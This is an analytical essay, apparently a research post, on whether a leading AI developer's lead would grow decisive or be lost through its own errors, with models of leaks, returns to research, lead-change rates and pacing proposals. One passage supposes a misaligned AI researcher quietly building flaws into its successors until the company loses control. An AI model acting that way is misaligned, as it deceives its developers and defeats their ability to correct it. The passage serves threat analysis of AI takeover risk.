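Experts disagree about how much automation would speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters considered whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Even in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, they put the chance at only 18%. This threefold speed-up is not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's 40, because AI was already advancing much faster than technology in general. The forecasters also answered before autumn 2026, when METR's figures suggested that AI was already making Anthropic's research considerably faster.

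### What decides whether a lead compounds

The outcome depends mostly on the leader's share of all progress, how quickly its discoveries leak, and the returns to research effort. The first two set a limit on the lead. If some private ideas leak every year, the leader's stock eventually stops growing, because old ideas leak as fast as it makes new ones. Its clock-time lead then settles at about

leader's share of new ideas × average time an idea stays secret.

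A leader that produces 30% of all new ideas and keeps each one secret for a year on average would be just under four months (0.3 years) ahead. With a 10% share, it would be about five weeks ahead. The lead would be shorter if followers had secrets of their own.

This limit in months is the same at any speed of progress, but it represents more ideas when progress is faster. When the rest of the field publishes 1,000 ideas a year, the leader with a 30% share never has more than about 430 private ideas, far short of the 3,000 that might be decisive. At 10,000 published ideas a year, its stock could reach about 4,300. That larger stock depends on Kokotajlo's claim that leaks would not speed up with research. If ideas leaked ten times faster too, the stock would stay at about 430.

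Nobody has measured the leak rate directly, but Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, infers it from the judgements of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. They supposed that a follower country was six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. For both to be true in Gan's model, the follower must at first get 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and only 19% from its own research. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks, and a leader that stopped would stay ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a leader could gain a lot from better security even if it could not slow its rival's own research.

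The returns to research effort determine how large a capability gap a fixed lead in time produces. Gan measures capability from 0, when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, but covers the second half in the last three months. Under Gan's growth equation, a six-month lead is a capability gap of about 0.06 at the start and about 0.7 at the end, if the follower stays six months behind.

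Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a more general equation that economists often use:

yearly improvement in capability = k × capability^r,

where k is a constant and r measures the returns. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, every improvement makes the next one proportionally faster. In a common version of the model, AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power, and r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ shows how much extra researchers speed up discovery, and β shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns are above 1 only if λ is larger than β.

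Suppose the leader is always six months ahead and starts out twice as capable as the follower. The equation gives these ratios between their capabilities:

| Returns to research (r) | At the start | After 3 months | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

The same six-month lead becomes less valuable when returns are low and far more valuable when they are high. The growth in the bottom row can't continue for long, because the leader's capability would become infinite after another month. Ord does not expect anything real to become infinite, and argues that even approaching that point is harder than such equations suggest.

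Ord's reason is that an AI system needs time to produce its successor. Ord calls this the generation time. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader can finish five generations in less than six months, before a follower six months behind has begun its first. But training and testing a large model can be shortened only so far, and Ord expects the most explosive growth to end when the generation time stops falling. If every generation takes three months, a six-month lead is only two generations, and two failed training runs in a row would erase it.

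## Whether a leading AI developer's errors would come in time

A leader's mistakes can keep it from dominating the world only if they make it lose first place before its lead becomes decisive. The chance of that depends on how often leaders lose first place and how long a lead takes to become decisive. Both are uncertain in AI, and even if the leader falls behind in time, the company that overtakes it may dominate instead.

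### The chance of falling in time

With a hazard rate of h and a window of T years before the lead becomes decisive, the chance that the leader falls first is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

At the 5% annual rate for leading consumer brands, a leader has about a 7% chance of losing its lead within a year and a half, and a 40% chance within ten years.

The lead in AI has been much less secure. It changed hands three times between January 2020, when Google measured its advantage in chatbots, and the end of 2026, not counting the contest among open-weight models. Three changes in seven years is 0.43 a year. Two changes can fall in the same year, so the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.43), or about 35%. Two of the three changes came mainly from the leader's own error, so the same calculation puts the chance of a change of that kind at about 25% a year.

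| Source of the rate | Chance per year | Within 1.5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer brands | 5% | 7% | 40% |
| Personal computer products | 26% | 36% | 95% |
| AI, changes due mainly to error | 25% | 35% | 94% |
| AI, all changes | 35% | 48% | 99% |

Three events are too few to give a precise rate. If changes arrive at random, a true rate from about 8% to 71% a year could plausibly have produced three in seven years, and the chance for an 18-month window would be between 12% and 85%. Even the bottom of that range is above the rate for consumer brands. The count also leaves out the end of Google's brief second lead, so it may be too low.

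### How long the window is

At 35% a year, the chance that the leader falls passes 50% after about 1.6 years, so a difference of a few months in T matters. The most specific recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected that a company would probably have an AI in 2027 that it preferred to a team of the best human AI researchers, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

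They reached these dates by several methods. A detailed model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, gave a median of February 2027 for the automated researcher. Extrapolating people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on the recent acceleration at a single company, so they don't independently support one another. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

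The forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even their most aggressive model at that time gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they thought had happened by November. Since they were that surprised within three months, their dates could be wrong by a year in either direction.

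These forecasts give dates for AI systems with certain abilities, not for a decisive advantage. The owners of such a system would still have to turn it into weapons, factories or political control while rivals with similar systems tried to stop them. If an AI that beats top experts arrived at the end of 2027, an 18-month window ending in mid-2028 would leave about half a year to build a lead large enough to dominate everyone. This seems possible only if technology as a whole sped up enormously.

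Other work is more consistent with a window of ten years. In Sytsma's simulations, the median time to a hundredfold gap in income was about ten years even when AI was improving AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to invent one system. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a country that gains a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. That route would probably take years, but it would give rivals fewer obvious moments to intervene.

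### Errors per year or per step of progress

The formula counts calendar years. If technology speeds up, the result depends on whether errors speed up with it. Suppose errors arrive per unit of progress, so that ten times the progress in a year brings ten times as many chances to fall. The chances for an 18-month window are then very different:

| Rate at the old pace | Old pace | 3 times the pace | 10 times the pace |
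|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 7% | 21% | 54% |
| 35% a year | 48% | 86% | Over 99% |

If errors arrive per calendar year, the chances in the "old pace" column apply however fast technology moves.

Probably only some of a leading developer's errors would come faster as research sped up. A developer can ruin a training run, choose the wrong design or miss a dangerous flaw with each new model, so these errors should speed up with research. Quarrels between executives, poor hiring and bad product strategy depend more on how people live and work, so they won't come ten times faster. Two of the three changes in the AI lead came within about eight months of each other, in late 2025 and early 2026, when progress was speeding up. This is weak evidence that lead changes keep pace with progress, because it rests on one short interval.

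People may also make worse decisions when technology speeds up and they don't. Forethought compares a tenfold speed-up to a century of normal technological change with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. An AI company's managers would face a milder version of this problem, with more decisions each week and less time to learn from each one.

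A leader usually keeps its position for some time after even a serious error. The delay was about a year and a half for OpenAI, which misjudged the market for programming tools, and nearly three years for Google, which was cautious with chatbots. If the delay stays that long in calendar time, a leader that makes such an error in 2027 would not lose its position until mid-2028 or later. Most errors that could unseat a leader within the next 18 months would then be ones it has already made. A faster rival might shorten the delay, but nobody has yet seen this happen during automated AI research.

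### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

Disk drive makers were slow to change because they were protecting existing profits, and Google had the same reason to hold back its chatbots. This motive is weaker for today's AI leaders. When a company that sells access to its models releases a new one, it replaces its own product, but if it waits, several rivals a few months behind will take its customers. The company can also use a better model in its own research, which displaces no sales.

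A related conflict over how to use its chips could slow a leader down. Chips that are serving customers can't train the next model, and a company with impatient shareholders might use too many to serve customers. But every large AI developer faces this choice, so the leader will lose its lead this way only if it chooses worse than its rivals do.

A new AI design could surprise a leader as new lithography machines surprised GCA. The big labs have organised their staff, chips and software around training large transformers, and a design whose parts worked together differently might make some of those habits harmful. But AI developers can recover much faster than lithography firms could, because they don't need to rebuild factories or wait years for better lenses. Followers matched the first reasoning models within months. A new design might set a leader back by only a few months, but that is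 enough to lose first place when the lead is only a few months long. Automated research could make such surprises rarer by letting the leader test many more designs, or more common by letting its rivals do so.

Misreading the market matters less for an AI lab than the business record suggests, because a lab can misjudge its customers and still lead in research. OpenAI misjudged its customers for programming tools, yet it had caught up with Anthropic in capability by November 2026. Lost sales hurt research by leaving less money for chips and salaries, but investors can cover the gap for a year or two. Misreading the market therefore probably does little harm to a lab's research within 18 months and much more within ten years.

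Internal politics has already led researchers to leave AI companies and take their ideas and experience to others. Automated research may weaken this effect. If AI systems do most of the work, a company loses less when a researcher resigns, and it can share its best methods with fewer people. But a small group would also hear fewer objections, so it might make larger mistakes before anyone noticed.

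Safety failure is the error that applies most clearly to AI. It grows more likely as systems become more capable, and it can stop a leader at once. The stoppages at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 each lasted less than three weeks, but a longer one could do more damage. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A three-month stoppage after a serious accident could therefore use up a leader's whole advantage. Researchers at RAND suggest that where damaging AI incidents are common, handling them well may give a company or country a competitive advantage.

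### How AI could remove some errors and add others

AI advisers could prevent some of the failures that ruined earlier leaders. Nokia's top managers couldn't judge how far their software was from completion, whereas a capable AI could read all the code, run the tests and give an estimate that middle managers hadn't softened out of fear. It might also have estimated for Intel's managers how likely three untried techniques were to be ready at once. Forethought expects advisers like these to help significantly, but thinks human brains and institutions' schedules would still limit how fast good decisions get made.

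Advice from AI models could help a leader keep its lead just when the lead matters most. If the company with the best models also has the best advice, it would make fewer mistakes than its rivals, and an error rate estimated from 2020 to 2026 would be too high. If every lab can buy equally good advice, the leader gains no advantage from it.

Managers could also come to trust a system that is wrong, or one that pursues goals of its own. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned AI researcher could build flaws into its successors while the company's results kept improving. This error would be catastrophic, but the company could stay well ahead of every rival until it lost control of its own systems.

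### Slowing down on purpose

A leader can also deliberately give up part of its lead to gain time for safety work. That isn't an error if the time is worth more than the lead it gives up, though its late releases might look to an outsider like those of a badly run company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress to require an industry-wide slowdown. Under one of his proposals, a company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

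A 60-day wait would delay the most powerful AI by more than 60 days, because it would apply to each new generation. But research would continue during each wait, because staff could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both results come from the same family of models, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

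Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version by itself, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. To see what a wait could cost a company that acted alone, suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival that doesn't wait and whose own pace stays the same:

| The leader's policy | Lead when AI research is fully automated | Lead when AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
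|---|---|---|
| No wait | 3 months | 3 months |
| 14 days | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | 1 month | None: the rival is 0.5 to 2 months ahead |

These estimated losses are probably too high, because a rival that copies the leader's discoveries would slow down too. Even so, they may explain why a company might accept a 14-day delay alone but want a law before accepting a 60-day one. If every American company had to wait equally long, their leads over one another, measured in time, would stay about the same, but their lead over China would shrink. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China could cover, and therefore wants an international agreement.

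Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin reports that the company wanted time to protect the models better and improve their alignment, and that no incident caused the delay. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Moving senior researchers to other work might well slow Anthropic more than the late start does.

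Critics doubt that such steps give up enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. An outsider could tell a deliberate slowdown from an ordinary delay only by seeing what the company did with the time.

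Slowing down also gives a leader more time to make mistakes. If a leader has a 35% chance of losing its lead each year, lengthening an 18-month window by 126 days raises its chance of losing the lead before the window ends from 48% to about 55%.

### One leader failing and nobody winning

If Anthropic stumbled in 2027 and OpenAI overtook it, OpenAI would have similar models and chips and the same opportunity to turn a lead into domination. So even if each leader is likely to fall, it can still be likely that some developer achieves domination.

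Suppose a company needs two uninterrupted years in first place for its lead to become decisive, and the lead changes hands at the rate it has in AI since 2020. The present leader has only about a 1% chance of staying ahead for ten years. But each two-year period has a 42% chance (0.65²) of passing without a change. Ten years contain five such periods, so the chance that at least one company gets its two years is at least

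1 − (1 − 0.42)^5 ≈ 93%.

Allowing a company's two years to start at any time raises the figure to about 99%. So the leader would almost certainly lose its lead, but some company would almost certainly still get the time it needed. If a lead took five uninterrupted years to become decisive, the chance would drop to about 37%. The example assumes that two years in front are always enough, but rivals or governments might stop a company that had led for that long.

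Errors could prevent anyone from winning under at least four conditions:

- **Leaders fall faster than leads grow.** This is the five-year case. It is more likely if AI research runs into limits and returns to research effort are low.
- **Each fall leaves the companies close together.** If thieves take the leader's model and several rivals get copies, nobody starts the next stage with much of an advantage.
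- **One error stops everybody.** A terrible accident at one company could lead governments to shut down similar work at all of them. The shutdown would have to include other countries, or the lead would simply move abroad.
- **Others use the delay.** Governments could spend the extra time on better security, defences against AI-enabled attacks or an agreement to share control.

In Sytsma's model, a follower gains much more by acting while the economic gap is small than by trying to stop a leader that has already pulled away. An error that delays the leader in 2027 might therefore help its rivals more than a worse error five years later.

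A strategy game offers some evidence of how several companies might share the outcome. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games in which players took the roles of governments and AI companies. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, frequently after one had stolen another's research. Occasionally, a team won a decisive advantage through cyberattacks before anyone had built such AI. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

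This is weak evidence that real races will end in a tie. It rests on the experience of three facilitators, and each turn covered about two years, so teams that would have finished many months apart could appear to finish together. The ties were also risky, because each team had to pass its own safety check and the story ended badly if any team failed. If three developers each had an independent 90% chance of building a safe system, all three would succeed only 73% of the time.

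No team in these games delayed its final deployment over safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Real companies have been somewhat more cautious, since OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. But those pauses were short, and neither came when the company thought it was about to win.

### Incompetence as a safeguard

The best argument for counting on a leader's mistakes is that domination requires success at many different things. A company would have to keep its research ahead, stop spies, hold on to key staff, avoid a government takeover, build weapons or factories it has never built, and keep control of its own AI. If it had an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each of these six tasks, it would succeed at all of them only 26% of the time, and a single failure would give its rivals the opening they need. No company has led AI for much more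 than three years since ChatGPT appeared. The protection that a leader's mistakes provide also doesn't depend on governments agreeing on anything.

The 26% figure overstates the strength of the argument because the six tasks are not independent. An AI good enough to keep a company's research ahead could also improve its security, plan its factories and advise it on how to handle the government. The company in front at the critical moment is also likely to have avoided the worst mistakes so far, so it may be less error-prone than past leaders were on average.

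A more serious objection is that incompetence doesn't reliably make a leader weaker. A company may lose its lead harmlessly by misjudging its customers, but if it misjudges its own AI, it may cause a disaster while it is still ahead. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks of AI very small, but Mowshowitz doubts that good management plus moderate caution would be enough for systems much more capable than today's. If Mowshowitz is right, a careless leader would be more dangerous than a careful one, whether or not it ever dominated anyone.

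Nobody can test this safeguard in advance or strengthen it when the danger grows, and people who trust it have less reason to prepare anything else. Governments could prepare without knowing which company will make mistakes or when. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however the race develops. Those measures would make any single lead less likely to be decisive, and a leader's mistakes would give governments more time to put them in place.
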